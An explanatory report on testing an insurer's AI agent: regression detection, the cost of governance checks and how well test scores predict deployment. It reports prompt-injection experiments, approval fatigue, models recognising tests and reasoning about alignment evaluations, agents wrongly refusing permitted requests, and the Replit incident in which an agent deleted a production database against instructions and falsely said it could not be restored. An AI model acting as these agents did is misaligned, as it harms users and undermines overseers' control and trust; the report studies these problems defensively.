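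$$\Lambda=\sum_i \ln\frac{P(\text{result}_i\mid 80\%)}{P(\text{result}_i\mid 90\%)}$$

Each success lowers the score by 0.12 and each failure raises it by 0.69. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the fall, testing stops with a pass at −2.25 or a fail at 2.89. An agent that never fails would pass after 20 runs. An agent whose true rate is either 90% or 80% would need about 54 runs on average, roughly half as many as a test of fixed size. (Bhardwaj gives 34 for the second case, but the paper's own formula gives 54.)

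In Bhardwaj's experiments, early stopping reduced the number of runs from 100 to 22. The agents passed every run, so each test reached the passing limit after exactly 22 runs. Savings would be smaller for an agent that sometimes fails. Bhardwaj had not yet tested the software on agents with deliberate faults, so the experiments don't show how well it catches a real regression.

Bhardwaj also reduces each trace to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool and how much the run cost. Comparing fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while comparing passes and failures detected none, because no agent's success rate had changed. A change in behaviour could be harmless, so detecting one is a good reason to read some traces, but not to block a release.

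In a regression test, the insurer can reuse the old version's stored traces, which would save about half the runs. The new version has no stored traces, so it must be run. The paper also reports a 100% saving from analysing stored traces instead of running the agent, but Bhardwaj acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that this can't work for a regression test.

### Looking for damage in groups of tasks

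Between the average and the single task, a team can look at groups of similar tasks. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, call these groups slices. They studied four changes to a programming agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They took the results for Kimi K2 and the two Claude models from the benchmark's public leaderboard and ran the other versions themselves:

| Change | Old success rate | New success rate | Slices that got worse |
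|---|---|---|---|
| Model: Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Model: Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First change of prompt | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second change of prompt | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The average rose after three of the four changes, but after every change, some slices got worse. The second prompt change raised the success rate by nearly 25 points, yet a fifth of the slices still got worse.

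To form the slices, the researchers measured ten features of each trace, such as the share of steps the agent spent testing its work. A search program then divided the tasks into slices of 5 to 19, looking for groups in which the agent behaved similarly and had nearly always passed or nearly always failed. After a change, CASPER runs one to four tasks from each slice and uses the results to rank the slices by how likely the agent is to have got worse on them. A team with little time can then test the highest-ranked slices first.

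CASPER's ranking placed worsened slices earlier than a random order did. The improvement ranged from 8% to 49% on a measure that averages the share of worsened slices found at each point down the list. But running four tasks from each of 52 slices takes 208 runs, already 42% of the full set. Muse and colleagues compared CASPER only with random ranking, and only on programming tasks.

The counts of worsened slices are probably too high. The researchers counted any rise in failures as a regression, even one extra failure in a slice of five. They also chose slices where the old version's results were nearly uniform, and a slice in which every task passed can only stay the same or get worse. If an agent has a 95% chance of success on each of ten tasks, there is a 40% chance that at least one will fail on a rerun, even if the agent hasn't changed. Setting the temperature to zero, as the researchers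 did in their own runs, does not remove this variation.

The insurer can avoid the selection problem by defining its groups before it sees any results. It could group requests by drug, by coverage rule or by the reason a nurse would escalate them, and apply the paired test to each group, with a correction for the number of groups. In a group of ten tasks, the test will detect only large changes. If no tasks are repaired, at least six must break for the two-sided p-value to fall below 0.05.

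### Replaying recorded incidents

An incident can be hard to turn into a test because the agent may not make the same mistake again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) addresses this by recording the points where a run could vary, such as calls to the model and to tools. A tester can later replay some of these steps from the recording and run the others with new code.

In one of their examples, someone asks an agent to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, and it sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The team adds a limit to the trading tool. The test sends the model's mistaken order from the recording to the new version of the tool and checks that the tool blocks it. If the test also replayed the tool's recorded response, it would show the bad sale whether or not the fix worked.

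Chawla and Koul built six such incidents, including an oversized refund and a deleted production file. In all six, their tests failed the faulty code and passed the corrected code. They then made 192 small alterations to the corrected tools. Of these, 82 changed the tool's behaviour on the recorded input, and the tests caught 51 of the 82 (62%). None of the alterations they missed let the recorded unsafe action through. Recording added only 23 microseconds to each step.

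These results show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would catch faults in practice. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together and used simulated models. Each recording also contains only one input, so a test could pass with a limit that blocks a sale of $190,000 but still allows one of $150,000.

Replay is most useful for checking the software around a model. The insurer could record a run in which the agent entered an approval under the wrong patient's number, then use the recording to test a new program that blocks mismatched numbers. It could repeat this test after every code change at almost no cost. But when the insurer changes the model or its instructions, the recording still contains the old version's decisions, so the insurer has to run the agent live to find out whether the new version makes the same mistake.

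### The Claude Code regressions

Even a company with extensive tests can miss a regression. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its programming agent to three changes in spring 2026:

| In effect | What Anthropic changed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Reduced the default amount of reasoning, to shorten delays | Users found the agent less intelligent |
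| 26 March to 10 April | Deleted old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful |
| 16 to 20 April | Told the agent to keep its messages short | The quality of its programming fell |

InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal tests caught none of the three problems, which is slightly unfair in the first case. The tests had shown that less reasoning made the agent slightly less capable, but Anthropic decided the shorter delays were worth it. Users disagreed, so the mistake was in how Anthropic weighed the results.

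The second problem got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. It arose only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, a condition few test tasks would include. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

The third change is the most similar to one an insurer might make. Anthropic added a length limit to the agent's instructions and tested it for several weeks, and its evaluations showed no regression. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit.

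A small test suite has little chance of detecting such a drop. Suppose the insurer wants a 90% chance of detecting a fall in its success rate from 90% to 87%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. If results change between versions on 10% of tasks, the insurer needs about 950 tasks, even if it compares both versions on the same tasks.

The traces may have contained a clearer signal than the scores. InfoQ describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had become more likely to edit code straight away instead of researching the problem first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but Bhardwaj's fingerprints are meant to detect this kind of change.

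Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. It also plans to be more gradual in releasing changes that might reduce quality, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. The insurer's testers could make the same mistake of using a different version from the deployed one if theirs had different permissions or experimental features.

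### What a frozen set can't reveal

A regression set has to stay fixed for the insurer to compare versions, but engineers gradually fit the agent to any tasks they can read. The set is partly meant to make them fix past failures, but a fix may be too narrow. Suppose the agent denied a request for a new cancer drug because it misread a rule about earlier treatments. An engineer could make the test pass by telling the agent to escalate every request for that drug, but the agent would still misread the rule for other drugs. The insurer can guard against this by writing several variations of each incident and keeping some of them hidden from the engineers.

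A frozen set also covers only failures that somebody has already seen or imagined. Before March 2026, testers of Claude Code had no obvious reason to leave a session idle for an hour and then resume it. Rerunning the existing tasks more often would not have exposed the bug.

The insurer therefore has to keep adding tasks to the regression set, separately from refreshing its main suite. Anthropic's training material recommends comparing the number of regressions that tests catch with the number that appear in live use. If most appear in live use, the set is missing something important. When the insurer adds tasks, it should also run the old version of the agent on them so it can count negative flips.

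## How is the cost of governance measured?

Checks on an agent's actions are part of the deployed configuration, so adding one can break something that used to work. Suppose the insurer installs a program that inspects each action before it takes effect. The program might stop a wrong refusal, but it might also stop a correct approval, or send a nurse a case that the agent could have decided. To judge whether the check is worthwhile, the insurer must compare the harm it prevents with its governance overhead, which is the time, money and human attention that checks, approvals and audit records require, plus the useful work lost because of them.

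### The parts of governance overhead

| Part | What to measure | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Added delay | Extra time from the start of a task to its end | The doctor gets the decision later |
| Computing and storage | Extra model calls, processing and audit records | A second model reads every refusal |
| Escalation rate | Share of cases or actions that go to a person | A nurse receives a borderline request |
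| Reviewer minutes | Working time per escalation | The nurse reads the file and decides |
| False denials | Share of permitted actions that the checks block | A check stops the approval of a covered scan |
| Unfinished tasks | Tasks the agent completes only when the checks are off | The agent gives up after a block |

*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes counting how often checks allow, rewrite or block an action, but reports no experiment. The insurer can collect these counts automatically, but nurses would have to review a sample of the blocked actions to estimate how many were blocked by mistake.

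A false denial is a mistake in applying the policy, which is different from the cost of the policy itself. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) simulated an agent handling 200 refund requests. The agent proposed 847 actions, of which the checks allowed 423, denied 312 and escalated 112. When McCann replayed the same proposals with the refund limit raised from $500 to $1,000, 89 of the denials disappeared. The original policy forbade those refunds, so the 89 denials were correct, and avoiding them would require a manager with authority over the limit to raise it, not better software.

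### Running the same tasks with and without the checks

The basic experiment is to run the same tasks with the checks on and off, keeping the model, instructions and starting states the same. The insurer should do this in its test environment, using some tasks where a check should intervene and some ordinary ones where it should not. It should count escalated cases separately, since they are neither successes nor failures until someone decides them.

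*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares agents with and without FORGE, a program that blocks any proposed action that breaks a set of formal rules. Three models attempted 164 airline and retail tasks from the TAU2 benchmark four times with FORGE and four times without it. In both cases, the models had the company's policy in their instructions.

| | Airline, without | Airline, with | Retail, without | Retail, with |
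|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| pass^4 | 58.0% | 67.3% | 71.9% | 74.6% |
| Average time per run | 67.1 s | 70.7 s | 63.8 s | 63.6 s |
| Average model cost per run | $0.257 | $0.266 | $0.256 | $0.261 |

The checks made the agents more useful as well as safer. When FORGE blocks a forbidden booking, the agent gets an explanation and can try something else, whereas it may have no way to undo a booking it has already made. FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model, and success on those rose by 31.1 percentage points, which accounts for the whole average gain. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also reports a case where blocking bad actions raised task success.

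The insurer can't assume it would see a similar gain. On the older τ-bench, an agent could pass many airline tasks by doing nothing, so a check that prevents changes may have an advantage on related tests. The gain also varied by model. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

In another test in the same paper, the checks were much more costly. A GPT-4o agent did 97 harmless office, travel and banking tasks, and also faced attacks in which a document or message contained instructions from an outsider. Each configuration ran the full set five times.

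| Checks | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder of the user's request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Reminder and a limited list of tools | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| Reminder and rules about where each instruction came from | 62.5% | 0.2% |
| Reminder and a ban on important actions after reading untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.3% |

Limiting the tools reduced useful work by about 10 points and prevented most of the attacks. The rules about where instructions came from reduced it by another 11 points and prevented nearly all the remaining attacks. The ban then reduced it by a further 29 points with no measurable gain in safety, so the two strictest configurations look equally good if you read only the last column.

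### Adjusting the comparison to the real mix of cases

Tests of checks usually contain far more dangerous cases than the job does, so they overstate the checks' benefits relative to their drawbacks. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate that tracks which data went into a file before the agent sends it anywhere. For one agent, the gate reduced unsafe effects from 52 to 6 in 120 runs under attack, and completed tasks from 104 to 100 in 120 harmless runs.

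The gate prevented 46 unsafe effects and left four tasks unfinished, but the tradeoff would be less favorable if attacks were rare. If only one real task in a thousand were under attack, then in 100,000 tasks the gate would prevent about 38 unsafe effects and leave about 3,300 harmless tasks unfinished, or 87 for each unsafe effect prevented. That could still be worthwhile if the unsafe effects were severe and a person could easily finish the abandoned tasks. The estimate is rough because it depends on a difference of only four runs.

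The insurer can make this adjustment with the weights in its operational profile. It should report the safety gained on dangerous cases, the usefulness lost on ordinary ones, and how many cases of each kind it expects in a month.

Replaying recorded proposals under different checks, as McCann did, uses fewer resources than running the agent again and removes chance variation from the comparison. But a recording can't show what the agent would have done after a check blocked it. In the FORGE tests, both the gain in success and much of the added delay came from what the agents did after being blocked.

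### The financial-rules harness

*Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) reports a much smaller test, using a harness for agents that answer questions about the rules of the UK's financial regulator. A supervising program blocks any answer that cites no rule and sends the question to a person. With these checks, the rate of unsafe actions fell from 0.33 to 0.08, and task success rose from 0.08 to 0.25.

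With the checks on, unsafe actions fell from four to one and successes rose from one to three, but there were only 12 tasks. Even if the checks prevented three unsafe actions and caused none, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.25. The agent was a simple word-matching program, not a language model, and it never correctly escalated a question by itself, so almost any rule that forced some escalations would have helped it. One in three of the escalations with the checks on was unnecessary.

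Sarkar also ran two pilots with a small language model on eight tasks. The checks never intervened in either pilot, so the results with and without them were identical. The settings were nominally the same in both pilots, yet the untrained model completed two tasks in the first and one in the second. Sarkar presents the work as a demonstration and considers this variation its main finding. The insurer could use the harness as a template for an experiment, but it could not use the figures to predict what its own checks would do.

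### How much delay the software adds

Developers who measure their own checks usually report very short delays:

| System | Added delay | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Prifti and colleagues | 33.3 ms per task | Stubs replaced all the AI models |
| Zhou | About 10 ms per workflow | Seven tool calls in a 60-second workflow, with real model calls |
| McCann | About 0.5 ms per decision | Repeated decisions on one computer |
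| Microsoft | 0.07 ms per action | One process, with no disk or network |

These figures are not directly comparable because a task can contain many actions and each action may need a decision. All four also come from people measuring their own systems.

In *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026) report a delay of 33.3 milliseconds, or 1.1% of the three seconds they assume a model call takes. Their system has validators that check the work before and after a coding agent does it, but they measured the delay with stubs in place of both the validators and the agent. If two validators each needed a three-second model call, one after the other, they would add six seconds, about 180 times the measured delay. The 33.3 milliseconds is a fair estimate of the time added by the surrounding software, such as saving records and issuing permissions, but not by the whole governance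 process.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives a more realistic measurement because it includes real calls to Claude. Over 90 runs, the checks took an average of 10 milliseconds in a workflow of about a minute, and 9 of those milliseconds were spent writing audit records. Each record took up about 250 bytes, so 2,000 records a day would fill half a megabyte. But the records contain cryptographic fingerprints of the messages rather than the messages themselves, so an insurer that keeps full traces would need more space.

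Audit records also account for most of the delay in McCann's system and in Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026). In Microsoft's benchmark, the slowest 1% of actions took at least 0.42 milliseconds, six times the median but still negligible compared with a model call. The benchmark doesn't include disk or network access, so an insurer whose checks query a separate policy server can expect longer delays.

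Timing the check alone also leaves out the extra work that follows a block. In the airline tests, FORGE's median check took less than a millisecond. But in a test of agents that look up drug labels, FORGE raised the average time per run from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the model cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. The agents often had to request approval and try again, which required more model calls. In the test with outside instructions, the rules about where instructions came from raised the median time by about 6% but the average by 30%, so some runs must have become much longer. The insurer should therefore time whole tasks and report the average and the slowest runs as well as the median.

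### Why delay alone misleads

People's time can easily outweigh all of this. Suppose the insurer's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each check adds 33 milliseconds. The checks take 66 seconds in total. If they escalate 4% of the actions and a nurse spends three minutes on each, the nurses' time in hours is

$$H=\frac{N\,e\,m}{60}=\frac{2{,}000\times 0.04\times 3}{60}=4$$

where N is the number of actions, e is the share escalated and m is the number of minutes per escalation. If a quarter of the escalations were unnecessary, one of those four hours was wasted.

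Doubling the software's speed would save 33 seconds a day, while reducing the escalation rate from 4% to 3% would save an hour. Escalations would also take far more time than the software in McCann's simulated refund agent. Its 847 decisions would take less than half a second in total at half a millisecond each, while its 112 escalations would take 5.6 hours at three minutes each.

The three minutes are an assumption, so the insurer should time its own nurses and use the average. The total workload is the average time multiplied by the number of cases, and a median would not reflect a few files that each take half an hour.

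Working time also differs from waiting time. A nurse might decide a request in three minutes after it has sat in a queue all day. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. The median time from code submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in each person's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in the later ones. A longer backlog or a change in the time of day when agents submit their code could explain the increase. A 10-hour delay matters far more to a patient waiting for treatment than any of the software delays in the table.

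### False denials

Even a fast check can be wasteful if it blocks good work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a record changes after an agent reads it but before the agent acts. At the insurer, a patient's cover might lapse while the agent is preparing an approval, and a check should then stop the approval. But if someone has only corrected the patient's phone number, the approval is still right.

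The researchers compared three checks on such changes in a database:

| The check blocks the action if | Harmless changes that caused a block | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 0 |
| The record has changed | 80% | 0 |
| A fact that makes the action safe has changed | 0% | 0 |

All three checks were equally safe on the conditions the researchers had specified. The second took 0.10 milliseconds and the third 0.19, so an insurer that chose the second for its speed would save 0.09 milliseconds but lose a great deal of useful work. The third check depends on somebody listing the facts that matter, and it missed all five extra hazards that fell outside its list. The researchers created every change deliberately, so the 80% is the block rate when a harmless change occurs, not the block rate across all actions.

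Agents wrongly refuse some permitted requests even without an outside check. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), agents that enforced a written policy on themselves rejected 8.79% of permitted requests in one set of tests and 9.21% in another. With a separately trained guard model, the rates were 7.48% and 5.92%, and violations also fell. An insurer that counted false denials only with the guard on would attribute to it errors that the agent makes without it.

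Even a low rate of false denials can add up, and a small test can't rule out a higher rate. According to *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% for the automated check in Claude Code. At that rate, 2,000 permitted actions a day would produce about eight false denials. Zhou found no false denials in 90 clean workflows, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3.3% of workflows.

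### Reviewers' accuracy and fatigue

Reviewers also make false denials, and they approve some actions that they should stop. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 proposed actions each, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| The screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
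| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People given more information made safer decisions, but they were slower and slightly more likely to reject good actions. It is uncertain whether the last screen works better than the full log. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

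Suppose that 10 of the insurer's 80 daily escalations contain a wrong action, and that its nurses do as well as the volunteers who used the best screen. They would stop seven or eight of the 10 wrong actions and reject about 10 of the 70 good ones. A with-and-without test run on the assumption that reviewers are perfect would overstate the safety gained and miss some of the useful work lost. Nurses who know the job may do better than unpaid volunteers, but they will also see far fewer unsafe proposals than the volunteers did, which could make them less alert.

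Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" to describe people approving so many actions that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that measured this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a session, the testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

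Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Testers who clicked through more requests may also have been less attentive from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. But even the early rate was low enough that the insurer shouldn't assume, without testing, that a human check works.

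A high approval rate alone is weaker evidence. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything by habit. Anthropic also reports that business users of the automated check complete about 25% more code changes than others. This difference might reflect the work lost to constant approvals, but the people who chose the automated check may already have been more productive.

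Yu and colleagues looked for signs of fatigue in ordinary code reviews. The approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of the reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The researchers think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, more approvals and fewer comments would be the right response.

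Frequent requests for approval can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that human review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they don't show how common automatic approval is or how often it does harm.

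The insurer can avoid the uncertainty about quality by mixing cases with known answers into the nurses' queue in its test system. The share of these cases that contain a wrong decision should be close to what the nurses will see in real work. The insurer can then record how many wrong decisions the nurses catch, how many correct ones they reject and how long each case takes, and compare the start of a shift with the end. If accuracy falls as the queue grows, the three minutes spent on an unnecessary escalation understate its harm, because it also makes the nurse more likely to miss the next wrong refusal.

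## How well do good test results predict behaviour in deployment?

A careful test suite produces a forecast, for example that the insurer's Agent B will succeed on about 93% of requests. Researchers have hardly begun to check whether such forecasts are accurate.

### What would count as proof

The most convincing evidence would come from many deployments. In each one, testers would record the agent's score before release and compare it with the agent's success afterwards, measured without the test's own grader. At the insurer, clinicians could review a random sample of real decisions without knowing the test results. A close match in one deployment could be luck. Even with ten deployments, the correlation between scores and outcomes would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level.

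The forecasts should also be more accurate than a simple guess, such as that a new version will do as well as the last one. The study should include some agents with poor test scores, which is difficult because organisations rarely release them. If every agent in the study had scored between 92% and 95%, researchers couldn't tell whether a score of 80% predicts worse behaviour in deployment.

There seems to be no published study that compares agents' earlier test scores with their later outcomes across many organisations, and hardly any studies come close. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, reviewed 84 papers and found that only 5% examined behaviour over time. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the real outcomes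 they are meant to represent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, want to rank agents by how well their results carry over to new conditions, but say that the evidence is too limited to confirm their case.

### Forecasts compared with real use

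The closest study mostly concerns a chatbot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed a reply and had a newer model write another. They counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool, then counted again in real traffic after the model's release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four OpenAI releases.

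For one release, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. But they had updated their method after the model came out, so these weren't strictly pre-release forecasts.

According to OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast of how often a behaviour would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Where a behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got it right in 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

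These results are encouraging but weaker than they look. Across all 20 behaviours, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming no change from the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed most, but nobody knows in advance which behaviours will change most. The same AI graders labelled the replies before and after release, so a behaviour that they failed to recognise would be missing from both counts.

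Companies can make similar comparisons with A/B tests. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) finalised its predictions about changes to a conversational AI before any user saw the changes, which is close to the right design. Its method beat the best of five other evaluators by 25.7 points on F1, a score that penalises both missed effects and false alarms. But it predicted user engagement, and the insurer doesn't need doctors to use its agent more. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares offline scores with users' reactions to suggested code edits. One offline measure of rejected suggestions had a rank correlation of 0.38 with real dismissals in one group of experiments and 0.62 in another. The paper treats these results as hypotheses and doesn't claim a validated ranking.

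Some of the best evidence for agents comes from Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five support agents there. The team scores each new version on real or simulated conversations and releases it in an A/B test only if it does at least as well as the current one. For the card-delivery agent, the paper reports a strong correlation between simulation scores and customer outcomes. Compared with earlier versions, a satisfaction score based on whether customers would recommend the service rose by 37 points, and the share of cases solved without human help rose by 29 points.

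This is good evidence that Nubank's tests help it improve its own agents, but weaker evidence about anyone else's tests, because it comes from the company itself and the correlation is across versions of one agent. The versions that failed the offline tests never reached customers, so nobody knows how they would have done. Customers can also be satisfied with a wrong answer, as a doctor might be when the insurer's agent approves a treatment that the plan doesn't cover.

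A randomised trial at the online marketplace Taobao measured an agent's results after release, but didn't compare them with earlier test scores. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. About half the workers supervised an agent that handled standard problems, while the others handled every chat themselves. With the agent, these standard chats were shorter, and customers returned with the same problem about as often as before. But customers gave substantially lower ratings, which a test of only speed and repeat contacts would have missed.

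### What happens when people replace part of a test

Two other studies changed one part of a test and measured the difference. The first, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. It replaced the automatic grader of SWE-bench Verified, a test for programming agents, with four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. They reviewed 296 patches from five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

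The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34%, for example, would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor style, breaking other code and failing to fix the bug.

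The study shows how far a pass rate can fall when the people who would receive the work judge it. It doesn't prove that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after a review. The maintainers' decisions were also hypothetical. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different now. The insurer could run a similar check by having a few doctors' offices review the agent's decision letters before release.

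The other study tested chatbots with real users instead of simulated ones. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems. They asked each person to name possible causes and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

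| Who used the chatbot | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: it received the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A simulated patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| A real person | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People without a chatbot were better at naming conditions than people with one, and about as good at choosing care. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of conversations, so users often left it out of their answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message also left out some of the necessary information.

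The chatbots' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the chatbots. Simulated patients' choices of care only weakly predicted real people's, and their success in naming conditions had no visible relation to real people's success. With only ten scenarios, the study could have missed a modest relationship. The participants were also acting out a problem, and all three models are old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

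### Why a careful suite can still fail

Simulated users can also make agents' test results misleading. Caban describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played the customer in τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were also less accurate for speakers of African American English. The insurer should therefore check its simulated clerk against real conversations with several kinds of clinic.

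**Cases and connected systems change.** *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams improved agents for industrial maintenance on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then tested each team's best version on 11 hidden scenarios about unfamiliar equipment. This was a second test, not a deployment. In the planning part, the rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 across 20 teams, although the average score fell by 11 points. In the execution part, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams.

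The competition paper's conclusion that public execution scores provide no information about hidden performance is too strong. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel and colleagues) gives a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.45, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. The execution teams' public scores also took only five different values, so they ranked the teams very coarsely.

Williams and colleagues found that a typical misbehaviour also varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. They also found that their largest forecasting errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the live system. If the software had been a perfect copy, the worst GPT-5.4 forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. For the insurer, an inaccurate copy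 of the claims system could distort a forecast more than a slightly outdated mix of requests would.

**People adapt to the agent.** In the Taobao trial, workers with an agent gave more attention to the difficult chats it couldn't handle, and switched away from them less often. A test of the agent alone would miss this benefit. But when workers took over after a customer had become frustrated with the agent, they made less effort, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. They did better when the agent had reached a technical limit, or when they chose to step in early. The insurer's nurses may also do less well with cases they receive after a doctor has sent several messages and become angry than with cases the agent hands over promptly.

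Models can recognise tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones. It seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

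A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that its alignment might be being tested in 26.8% of runs. The figure was 1.2% in tests for cheating on tasks and zero in ordinary tests of ability. A monitor rated such reasoning as affecting the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. But these figures don't measure how differently the model would have behaved if it had thought the case was real. The insurer can easily repeat the first part of this experiment, recognition when asked, by mixing test traces with real ones and asking a model to pick out the tests. If the model succeeds, the reasons it gives will show which clues to remove.

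### The Replit database

A well-known accident shows how little an incident can reveal about earlier tests. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted the application's production database, which held its live records, although he had told it not to change anything without permission. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he could. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

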